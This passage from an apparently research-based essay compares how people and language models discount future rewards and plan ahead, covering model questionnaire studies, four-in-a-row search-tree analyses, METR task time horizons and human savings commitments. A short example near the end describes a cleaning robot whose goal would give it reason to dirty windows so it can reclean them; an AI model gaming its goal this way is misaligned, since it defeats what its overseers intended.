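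Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both built to reason before answering, came close to this. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while a small Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question. GPT-4o tended to discount more when told to think of the future. The question format may have caused some of these results, because a model has to work through eight choices and return only a row number. A model could fail at that task but still answer sensibly if given each choice separately.

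*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined whether language models' choices form consistent systems of value. Its researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums one to 60 months later, and drew a discount curve from the answers. GPT-4o's curve closely matched a hyperbola but not an exponential curve. Across the models, hyperbolas fitted the larger ones better.

The comparison left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, which is reasonable for studying the curve's shape but can't show how many models have one. The shape doesn't show patience either. A hyperbola with a large k falls very quickly at first, and its long tail may carry little weight in practice, so hyperbolic discounting need not imply "considerable weight on future value", as *Utility Engineering* argues it does. We would need the fitted k to compare GPT-4o with people. Even a perfect hyperbola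 might come from something other than time preference, since Enke and colleagues found nearly the same curve when people valued payments that involved no delay.

The two results for GPT-4o come from tests that used different sums, delays and ways of asking, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they make it hard to claim that GPT-4o has a single discount rate.

### Choosing under a deadline

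Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models notice that a payment will come too late. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts added a time horizon and told the model to choose whatever brought the greatest benefit within it. With a two-year horizon, for example, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The researchers gave 30 models a set of 960 prompts that varied the horizon, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the surrounding text.

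The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment. When the horizon is one to five years, they should never choose it.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

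At horizons of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B and the main subject of the paper, mostly chose whichever option was listed first, which made it seem to be guessing. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment in at most 6 per cent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B made a different mistake. It chose the late payment more often as the horizon grew from one year to five, although the payment still couldn't arrive in time.

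Several of the most capable models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by applying a simple cut-off, choosing the six-month payment for any horizon under ten years, rather than reasoning about delivery. But the larger payment always arrived at ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would have the same cut-off. Better evidence for their view is that two smaller Claude models, though not Claude Opus 4.7, became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both payments arrive in time. Moving the larger payment to year seven would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that checks delivery dates would move its cut-off to seven years.

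This test measures whether a model can apply a time limit on its goal scope. The instruction gives the model a goal that ends on a certain date, and money that arrives afterwards contributes nothing to that goal, so a patient agent and an impatient one should both take the $20,000. A correct answer therefore isn't evidence of patience, and a model that wrongly chooses the ten-year payment isn't showing unusual concern for the future.

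The prompts with no time horizon are better tests of patience, but only when the later sum is $100,000. A person with a k of 0.013 would narrowly prefer $300,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months, and would clearly prefer $500,000, so those offers don't distinguish such a person from a more patient one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 waited for the $100,000 in 94 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 63 per cent. GPT-5.4 always waited once the sum reached $300,000. An exponential discounter would wait for the $100,000 only with an annual discount rate below about 18 per cent.

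Even here, the order of the options can create the appearance of a preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time the six-month option came first, and 23 per cent of the time when it came second. Its overall rate was 62 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for the later payment.

### Preference or imitation

A person who says she would take $31 today expects to have some use for the money, but a language model that gives the same answer receives none. The Qwen models also answered Kirby's questionnaire explicitly in the role of a person, so their answers may be predictions of what such a person would say. Qwen3-4B's stated reasons support this interpretation, since it cited immediate needs and the risk of inflation, neither of which affects a language model.

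Kirby's control group scored about 0.013 and the models scored far lower, so if the models are imitating people who take surveys, they do it badly. They may instead be repeating the advice people give about money, which tends to favour waiting. Qwen3-8B's answers as a heroin user fit this explanation. Real heroin users in Kirby's study were less patient than other people, but when Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 items and spoke of building better habits, as a counsellor might.

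Some evidence suggests that the answers depend on more than the wording of each question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. When they added this pattern to the model's activity, the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold, and the model's open-ended writing shifted from urgent problems to strategy. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has this pattern because it gives weight to later outcomes or because it has learned what far-sighted text looks like.

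Changing the role a model is given can help separate them. Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini chose later payments when told to act as an AI or a finance minister, and earlier ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. People also choose differently when their circumstances change, so this shift alone doesn't prove imitation. But if a one-sentence role can determine how patient a model appears, its k is a property of the model and the prompt together.

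In all four studies, the models chose between payments that would never arrive. A stronger test would give a model a choice whose later result matters to a task it is doing. For example, a coding agent with a fixed number of steps could either fix one fault now or spend several steps on a tool that would fix three faults later. We would have better evidence of a time preference if the agent kept making the same trade-off under different instructions, and the announcement test from the previous section showed that it had foreseen the later benefit.

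## Measuring how many steps ahead people and language models plan

To estimate how far ahead a board-game player plans, researchers need many of her moves and a way to separate her lookahead from her rules of thumb, because either can produce the same move. For example, a player who blocks her opponent's row of three may have looked ahead and seen that she would otherwise lose, or she may just be following a rule to block rows of three.

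### Inferring depth from people's moves

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this with four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers wrote a program that imitates a player. It quickly scores each position by counting features such as two or three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then searches through promising moves, the opponent's best replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, revising the scores as it goes. In one illustration, a move's score falls from 2.3 to 0.3 after the opponent's best reply is included. The program makes humanlike mistakes because it drops moves that look bad at first and sometimes overlooks a feature.

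For each person, the researchers looked for the settings that made the program most likely to choose that person's moves. If the program searches too little, it falls into traps the person avoids, and if it searches too much, it finds wins the person misses. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the fitted program finds, counted in plies (single moves by either player). The estimates were between 4 and 6 plies.

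On a 36-square board, the fitted programs predicted about 41 per cent of the moves that weren't used to fit them. The squares the programs searched also matched fairly well with those that ten players looked at in an eye-tracking experiment. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed. But their play didn't improve, apparently because they also overlooked more features when they had longer.

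Planning depth increased with practice. Thirty people played five sessions, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points in total. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same rise in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* that people barely search ahead when they first encounter a game.

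The figure of 4 to 6 plies may be too high. Players said they looked less far ahead, and earlier studies found lower numbers. The program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, while people tend to stop, and the estimates fell when the researchers made it stop earlier. The program also plans later moves only loosely. The finding that people plan further ahead with practice is more secure, since it held under a range of stopping rules.

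How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at gem-collecting puzzles with programs that planned between one and eight steps ahead. The three-step program best matched people on puzzles that required three steps, and the study reports the same pattern at every depth up to eight. A person who looks one step ahead in an easy puzzle may therefore be able to look much further.

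### Lines of play that people abandon

A planner can save effort by searching some sequences less deeply than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost them a known amount, and they had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 possible sequences.

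Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. A gain of 140 could follow, so someone who accepted a loss of 70 to reach it would end up 70 ahead. People managed this in a short sequence, but when the same moves came later in a longer sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

Huys and colleagues conclude that people stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they imagined the large loss, and so never considered the gain that followed. The volunteers weighted a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but this didn't fully explain their choices without the early stopping. They stopped about as readily in the groups where stopping lost them points as in the group where an equally good route always avoided the large loss.

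This looks like impatience, since the person refuses a loss now for a larger gain later, but the gain was only a few key presses away. Huys and colleagues also included a general tendency to stop searching, which they call "discounting". As with the robot that can break down at any step, a constant chance of stopping has the same effect as exponential discounting. Someone who has a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each step, and counts everything beyond as zero, weights later outcomes on average like someone with a discount factor of 0.8. An experimenter could distinguish impatience from a tendency to stop searching by making each step take longer. An impatient person would then give later outcomes less weight, while someone who tends to stop searching early would give them the same weight as before.

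### Reading depth from a language model's text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text, the reasoning trace, for the moves a model considered. The length of the trace is a poor guide to planning depth. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the "planning depth" of Llama models in a Vietnamese board game by counting the reasoning steps they wrote per move. The largest model sometimes wrote more than 250 steps, although games lasted at most 25 rounds. A smaller model that wrote fewer steps was about equally strong, winning 38 per cent of its games against the largest model and drawing 22 per cent.

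Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, counted the moves instead. They held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, counting three of them twice because they played at two effort settings. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. The companies provide only summaries of the reasoning for 13 of the models, so the researchers analysed 9,696 complete traces from the other 14, covering 1,092 games.

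They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree, with the model's possible moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, the model's answers at the third and so on. To check the trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, and the maximum depth matched GPT-5's in 98.6 per cent of them.

The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the models, with a mean of 1.78. A model with a depth of 1.00 lists moves it could make but no replies to them. Models that wrote larger trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B both wrote larger trees and won more games at its high effort setting than at its medium one.

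Chen and colleagues then asked whether breadth (the number of first moves considered) or depth explained the wins. Breadth predicted a model's win rate, and adding depth did not detectably improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that looking deeper doesn't help, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

A model might write about an opponent's reply and then ignore it when choosing a move. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for predicting a model's move from the tree of moves it considered. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces that to −10. Move B leads to a position worth 3, which the best reply reduces to 2. A "full-tree" rule works back from the end of each line and predicts B. A "myopic" rule looks only at the position right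 after the model's move and predicts A.

Another rule mixes the two. For a line two plies deep, it scores a move as

(1 − γ) × (value straight after the move) + γ × (value after the opponent's best reply)

In the example, A scores 5 − 15γ and B scores 3 − γ, so B scores higher if γ is above about 0.14. The mixed rule is the same as the myopic rule at γ = 0 and the full-tree rule at γ = 1.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable traces. When exactly one of the rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In the human study, by contrast, programs that searched ahead predicted people's moves better than programs that didn't.

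This γ measures how much a model's choice reflects positions deeper in the tree. It does not measure time preference, because a win in five plies is worth the same as a win in one. If γ did measure patience, these results would seem inconsistent with the low discount rates that some language models show on questionnaires about money. A model can prefer $85 next week to $31 today and still ignore its opponent's next move.

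The values of γ depend partly on how the researchers score positions. When they repeated the analysis with a more general set of board features, γ fell to zero for 10 of the 13 models but was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the others. Those three models would choose B in the example. The myopic rule also takes some account of the future, because it counts the opponent's unblocked rows, where the opponent could soon win. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games. They could make some far-sighted choices without searching far ahead, like the warehouse robot that had learned what a position was worth.

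Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again based on what remained. They always removed the final decision so that the model couldn't copy it. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

| What the researchers removed | Text about the chosen move | Text about a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision and all text about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
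| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of cases. The models therefore relied on what they had written about the chosen move, but the paragraphs about first moves were almost enough to restore the original choice.

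The deeper search may still have contributed to the choice. A paragraph that concludes "this move looks strong" mentions only a first move, so the researchers would have put it back even if the model had reached that conclusion by working through several replies. The experiment shows that a model rarely needs to reread its deeper analysis to make the same choice again, but the model might not have written the same conclusion without that analysis.

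Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep moves might be sensible. If a model often makes mistakes in tracking the board, its prediction of a position four plies ahead may be wrong, so it should give that prediction less weight. Gabaix and Laibson's noisy forecaster gives less weight to distant rewards for the same reason.

Researchers inferred people's planning depth from their moves but read the models' depth from text, so the gap between people's 4 to 6 plies and the models' 1 to 3.48 partly reflects the method. Fitting the same program that imitates players to both sets of moves would give a fairer comparison. The results also come from a single game, and the depth analysis excludes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models whose full traces were unavailable. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

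### Planning that a model doesn't write down

A trace may also omit some of a model's planning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far models can plan without writing anything. Each of their puzzles has several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model receives a list of the links between points and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is right, so the model has to trace the links in a single pass through its network.

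A very small model learned to do this for branches of three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples, with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained on five steps could sometimes solve eight-step puzzles. These figures are the greatest depths at which the models did detectably better than guessing, so the answers at those depths weren't necessarily reliable. When the researchers trained models to write out the steps, the models solved puzzles of 20 steps, the longest in the test.

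A model might therefore have considered more of a game than the 3.48 plies it wrote down. But following a branch for seven steps is easier than looking seven plies ahead in four-in-a-row, where every move allows many replies. The small model also seemed to trace the links backwards from the end, which a player can't do without knowing how the game will end.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some Qwen models planned ahead in ordinary sentences without writing the plan out. The models represented a word such as "accountant" internally before they wrote it, which led them to write "an" instead of "a". Larger models did this better. When writing rhyming couplets, models often chose the rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones rarely planned far ahead.

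Evidence from longer reasoning also suggests that language models don't plan far ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it reasoned. One task asked whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a list. The predictions were no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90 per cent. On easier tasks, the networks could roughly predict the answer from the start.

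This shows that the model hadn't computed the answer in advance, though it may have planned how to find it. Similarly, a shopkeeper adding up a bill plans from the start to add every item, even though he won't know the total until he has added the last one.

### Task time horizon

METR, a charity that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the task time horizon, which people can easily mistake for planning depth. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If a system has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The system itself may take ten minutes or a whole day to complete such a task.

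METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), after timing human experts on a range of software tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

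where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and h = 16 hours, the system succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert four hours, so its 80 per cent horizon is four hours.

In 2025, the best systems had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes. By May 2026, the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* showed about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 12-hour figure is more usable.

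METR revised its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful.

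Equal increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work, where success is harder to define.

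### A long task done in short steps

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't reveal planning depth. Suppose a company converts an old program to a new version of a programming language. The new version breaks 200 separate parts, and an expert would need about five minutes to repair each, or nearly 17 hours in all. An AI agent runs the program, reads the first error message, makes the change most likely to remove that error, and runs the program again. It looks at each error only after fixing the previous one. After 200 repairs the program works, and the agent has completed a 17-hour task by looking one step ahead.

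The agent needs to plan much less because it can respond to error messages. If each repair has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the agent never checks, it gets all 200 right 13 per cent of the time. If it notices each failure and retries once, with the same chance of success, it finishes 98 per cent of the time.

The horizon can also grow while planning depth stays the same. An agent that never corrects its mistakes and fails at 1 per cent of repairs has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, which would take an expert just under six hours. Halving the failure rate to 0.5 per cent raises this to 138 repairs, or about eleven and a half hours, though the agent still looks one step ahead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

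A short task can require much deeper planning than a long one. A chess problem that asks for checkmate in five moves takes nine plies, five by one side and four by the other, yet a strong player may solve it in ten minutes. An AI system that fails to solve it could still complete the 17-hour conversion.

Researchers could test whether an agent plans ahead during a long task by giving it an early choice with a drawback that appears only much later. Suppose the agent must first choose how a program stores dates, and the quicker format will force it to redo 50 repairs near the end. An agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the quicker format unless it is told about the extra work. An agent that chooses the slower format without being told may have planned that far ahead, or it may be relying on experience of earlier projects. Testing it on an unfamiliar version of the problem would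 help show which.

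## How people plan for decades while discounting steeply

Kirby and colleagues found an average k of 0.013 per day among people who did not use drugs. Someone with that k values $100 in ten years at about $2 today. People like this can still train for careers, build hospitals and pay into pensions, partly because a ten-year plan doesn't need many steps.

### Ten years in five steps

The site manager can divide her ten-year hospital project into five two-year stages: prepare the ground, lay the foundations, put up the shell, install the pipes and wiring, and fit out the wards. The end of each stage is a subgoal, an intermediate result she can plan towards without working out everything that follows.

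She then divides the first stage into five steps of about five months, each step into five steps of a month, and each month into five tasks of about six days. Four levels of five steps make 625 tasks, enough for the whole hospital, yet she never looks more than five steps ahead. That is similar to the 4 to 6 plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people playing four-in-a-row, although about half of those plies are the opponent's moves.

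Subgoals also greatly reduce the number of possibilities to consider. If the manager has three options at every step, there are 3⁶²⁵ possible sequences of 625 steps, a number with 299 digits. Planning in fives requires 156 short plans with 243 possible versions each, or about 38,000 versions in total.

The method works only if the stages are mostly independent. If she plans the floors without thinking about the scanner that arrives in year nine, the floors may be too weak to hold it. Building standards prevent many such mistakes because they let her rely on earlier builders' experience instead of foreseeing each problem herself.

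A school-leaver who wants to be a surgeon also needs to know that a subgoal, such as a place at medical school, is worth reaching. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people simulate as many steps as their time and memory allow, then add a stored value for whatever comes after. The warehouse robot did something similar when it used a learned estimate of the position at step three. In the same way, she can aim for medical school without simulating the years of training that follow. The paper's stored values come from habit, however, and nobody starts medical school often enough to form one, so she probably relies on what parents and teachers have told her.

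### Impatient now, patient later

Subgoals explain how someone can work out a ten-year plan, but not why they would care about the result. The shape of the hyperbolic curve is part of the answer. At k = 0.013, a reward keeps only 17 per cent of its value when it is delayed from today to a year from now, but 91 per cent when it is delayed from year 10 to year 11. For a reward already t days away, the share of value that survives another year's delay is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 365)).

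| Extra year of waiting | Share of value kept | Interest needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Today to year 1 | 17% | 475% |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 55% | 83% |
| Year 5 to year 6 | 84% | 19% |
| Year 10 to year 11 | 91% | 10% |
| Year 30 to year 31 | 97% | 3% |

An exponential discounter who kept 17 per cent of the value over the first year would also keep 17 per cent of what remained over each later year. $1 million in ten years would be worth less than 3 cents today to that person, but about $20,600 to the hyperbolic discounter.

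This shape also leads to preference reversals. Suppose a man with k = 0.013 can have $1,000 in ten years or $1,500 in eleven. He values them at $21 and $28 today, so he plans to wait for the $1,500. After ten years, he can have the $1,000 at once, and the $1,500 is worth only $261 to him, so he takes the $1,000. He changes his mind about 21 months before the $1,000 is due, when both are worth about $105 to him.

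Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, looked for preference reversals among 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. Their questions included a choice between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and a choice between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5 per cent of people were more patient in the distant choice, as a hyperbolic curve predicts. But 19.8 per cent were less patient in it, which the curve can't explain and which Ashraf and colleagues regard as mostly noise. If noise causes as many reversals in one direction as in the other, only about 8 per cent of the clients reversed for any other reason.

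A hyperbolic curve may make people willing to plan for the distant future without necessarily making them willing to pay for it. If a woman with k = 0.013 invests $100 at 5 per cent interest, she will have $432 in 30 years, but that is worth only $3 to her today. Even promising to invest $100 ten years from now doesn't appeal to her, because she values the $100 she would give up at $2.06 and the $265 it would become by year 30 at $1.85. If she applied this curve to every decision, she would have a pension only if someone else arranged it.

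### Agreeing today to save later

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler designed a savings plan, Save More Tomorrow, for employees who want to save but keep putting it off. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement savings. Their take-home pay doesn't have to fall, and they can leave the plan at any time.

According to *Save more tomorrow* (2004), participants raised their average saving rate from 3.5 per cent of income before the plan to 13.6 per cent after 40 months. Employees chose whether to join, so some of the increase may reflect the kind of people who signed up.

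Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can explain why the advance agreement helps. A person who discounts this way reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fixed share, then discounts it exponentially. Suppose an employee halves the value of anything later than today, discounts it by a further 4 per cent a year, and can earn 5 per cent a year on savings. If she saves $100 today, she will have $432 in 30 years, but that is worth only $67 to her now, so she spends the $100.

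If her employer asks today whether she will save $100 next year, she values that $100 at only $48. By the same retirement date it will have grown to $412, which she values today at $63, so she agrees. When next year comes, the $100 is immediate and she would rather spend it, so she saves it only if she doesn't get round to cancelling the agreement.

Many people cancel automatic saving plans. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied American workplace pensions that enrol new employees automatically or raise their contributions every year unless they object. It compared 62,430 people hired at nine firms in the year after such a policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases added 0.2 per cent.

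In a larger group of 21 firms with automatic increases, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 per cent accepted the third. Employees without the automatic policies also raised their contributions over time, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The average effect of the policies was 0.6 per cent of income, whereas a calculation based on the first year of employment and the high acceptance rates in earlier research would have put it at 2.6 per cent.

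Choi and colleagues warn that nine firms is a small sample. Their results are compatible with the earlier trial, because its participants had chosen to save more, while automatic increases also apply to people who never asked for them. But the results suggest that an arrangement people can easily leave adds only a little to the savings of a whole workforce.

### Locking money away

Some people want an arrangement they can't easily leave. After their survey, Ashraf and colleagues offered 710 randomly chosen clients of the bank an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target the client had set. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, yet 202 people (28 per cent) opened one, and 167 of them also bought a savings box that only the bank could unlock.

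A year later, the clients who received the offer, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than the control group. That was only about $8, but it equalled 81 per cent of what clients had saved beforehand.

Women whose survey answers had reversed in the hyperbolic direction were more likely to open the account, while reversals in the other direction didn't predict who would open it. This suggests that some of the hyperbolic reversals were more than noise. The result is also hard to explain with Gabaix and Laibson's noisy forecaster, who has no reason to want a commitment.

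Nearly half of those who opened the account were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday, and another fifth were saving for education, so the experiment doesn't show that people will commit themselves for decades.

People can also choose a commitment that is too weak. In the field experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own deposit schedule and the penalty for missing it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of the savers broke the agreement and lost money. The paper suggests that they may have set their penalties too low to overcome the temptation to stop saving.

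Commitment, such as locking money away, is a natural remedy if people's discount curves make them change their minds. Newall and Peacey (2026) propose instead, in *It will be worth it, in the end*, that people favour short-term rewards because they have limited ability to reason through complex choices. If they are right, simplifying the choice might help some people more than commitment would.

### Whose patience a pension fund shows

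A pension fund can hold a worker's money for forty years even if no one involved is patient. Her employer may have enrolled her automatically, the fund's managers receive a salary every month, and the rules limit what she can withdraw before she retires.

We can learn more about her own patience from what she does when she is free to take the money. Choi and colleagues found that when employees left a firm, 42 per cent of the money in their pension accounts was paid out in cash. The restrictions had done much to keep that money saved. But the 42 per cent isn't a direct measure of impatience, because some of the employees may have needed the money after losing their jobs, and American employers can close accounts below $1,000 unless the worker asks to move the money elsewhere.

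The people who made the rules needn't have been especially patient either. Voters who wouldn't save today may support a law that makes everyone save from next year, just as employees agree to save out of a future pay rise.

A cathedral can take 150 years to build without any worker planning that far ahead or valuing what happens after his death. Masons get their wages every week, and a donor may enjoy public honour as soon as he gives. Each generation inherits a half-finished building and may find it more useful to add a roof than to leave it open to the rain. The drawings and the organisation that keeps them let the project span that long.

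Some of the builders may still have cared about the finished cathedral. To find out, we would need to know what they did when the immediate rewards disappeared. If the masons went home whenever the wages stopped, their work is poor evidence of patience. Continuing unpaid on a building they would never see finished would be better evidence, though they may also have enjoyed the work or expected a reward in heaven.

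### Whether people who plan more discount less

Solway and colleagues found no relationship between how much people plan ahead and how steeply they discount. If planning ahead makes people patient, those who plan more should discount less. Some participants did the planning task and the money task up to 674 days apart, which could have hidden a link, but the 51 who did both on the same day showed none either.

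A smaller experiment in New York did find a link. In the experiment, 494 people made 102 choices between a sum of money that day and a larger sum 4 to 180 days later, and were actually paid one of the sums they chose. Thirty-two of them also did a two-stage planning task similar to Solway and colleagues'. Among these 32, people who planned more chose the later sum more often (correlation 0.38), but their planning was unrelated to their fitted discount rate k (correlation −0.07).

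The researchers then used response times to separate each person's general leaning towards one option from how effectively they weighed the particular sums and delays. Planning correlated with how effectively people weighed the sums and delays, at 0.33, but not detectably with their general leaning. The researchers suggest that standard measures of discounting mix the two, which would help explain why other experiments found no link.

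The sample is too small to settle the matter. With 32 people, a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64. A correlation of 0.33 or stronger, in either direction, would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time if there were no link.

There are also good reasons to expect a weak link. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of someone who can have $100 today or $125 in four weeks. Her salary will arrive on the same day as the $125, but without extra money she will exceed her overdraft limit next week and pay a heavy fine. If the fine is more than $25, she should take the $100, a choice that looks impatient but comes from thinking ahead.

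In brain experiments, planning and discounting have sometimes changed in opposite directions and sometimes in the same direction. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review, cites experiments in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, made people plan less and discount more. Solway and colleagues cite others in which disrupting the right side of this region reduced both planning and discounting. They also note that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, has increased both.

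There is stronger evidence that imagining the future makes people choose more patiently. In the experiments, people picture a specific event, such as a holiday, that will happen around the time of the later payment. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who imagined the future would choose more patiently than about two-thirds of those who didn't. The effect stayed statistically significant after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

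Imagining future events also reduces discounting in teenagers. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) compared the choices of 44 people aged 13 to 16 with and without prompts to do so. Vividly recalling the past doesn't work as well. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found in three experiments that it did not reliably reduce discounting.

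But imagining a holiday in six months can make it clearer without the person working out any of the steps that lead to it. Gabaix and Laibson's model would predict more patient choices from that added clarity alone. Measured patience can also change when people look at the options differently. *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (2017) reports experiments in which encouraging people to compare amount with amount and delay with delay substantially reduced their discounting, although most of them said it hadn't affected their choices.

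A better test of whether planning causes patience would train people to plan more deeply, for example through practice at four-in-a-row, and measure their discounting before and after. The evidence so far suggests that planning and patience are separate in people but may be modestly correlated. Even if the correlation of 0.38 is accurate, differences in planning would account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in how often people chose to wait. Someone's impatience about money is therefore weak evidence about how far ahead they can plan.

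## Working out how much of the world a goal refers to

Two people can save with equal patience and plan equally well but have very different goals. If one wants enough to live on after she retires and the other wants to fund a school that stays open as long as the town exists, their bank statements might look the same for forty years.

A goal's scope depends on which things count toward it, where they have to be, over what dates, and whether any finite achievement would satisfy it. Suppose a town council gives a cleaning robot the goal of clean windows. What counts might be windows that are clean or windows that the robot has cleaned. In the second case, the robot has a reason to make the windows dirty again so that it can clean them.

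A robot's goal of having clean windows might cover only the town hall or every building in the country. The windows might have to be clean for a wedding on Saturday, or always. The goal's scope in time depends on when the windows must be clean, so a goal about Saturday still refers to one day even if the robot starts work on Monday.

The last question is whether the robot can ever finish, because the answer depends on the answers to the others. The robot can finish if its goal is for every window of the town hall to be clean at noon on Saturday, but it can never finish if the goal includes every window that anyone will ever build.

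### Two meanings of "narrow"

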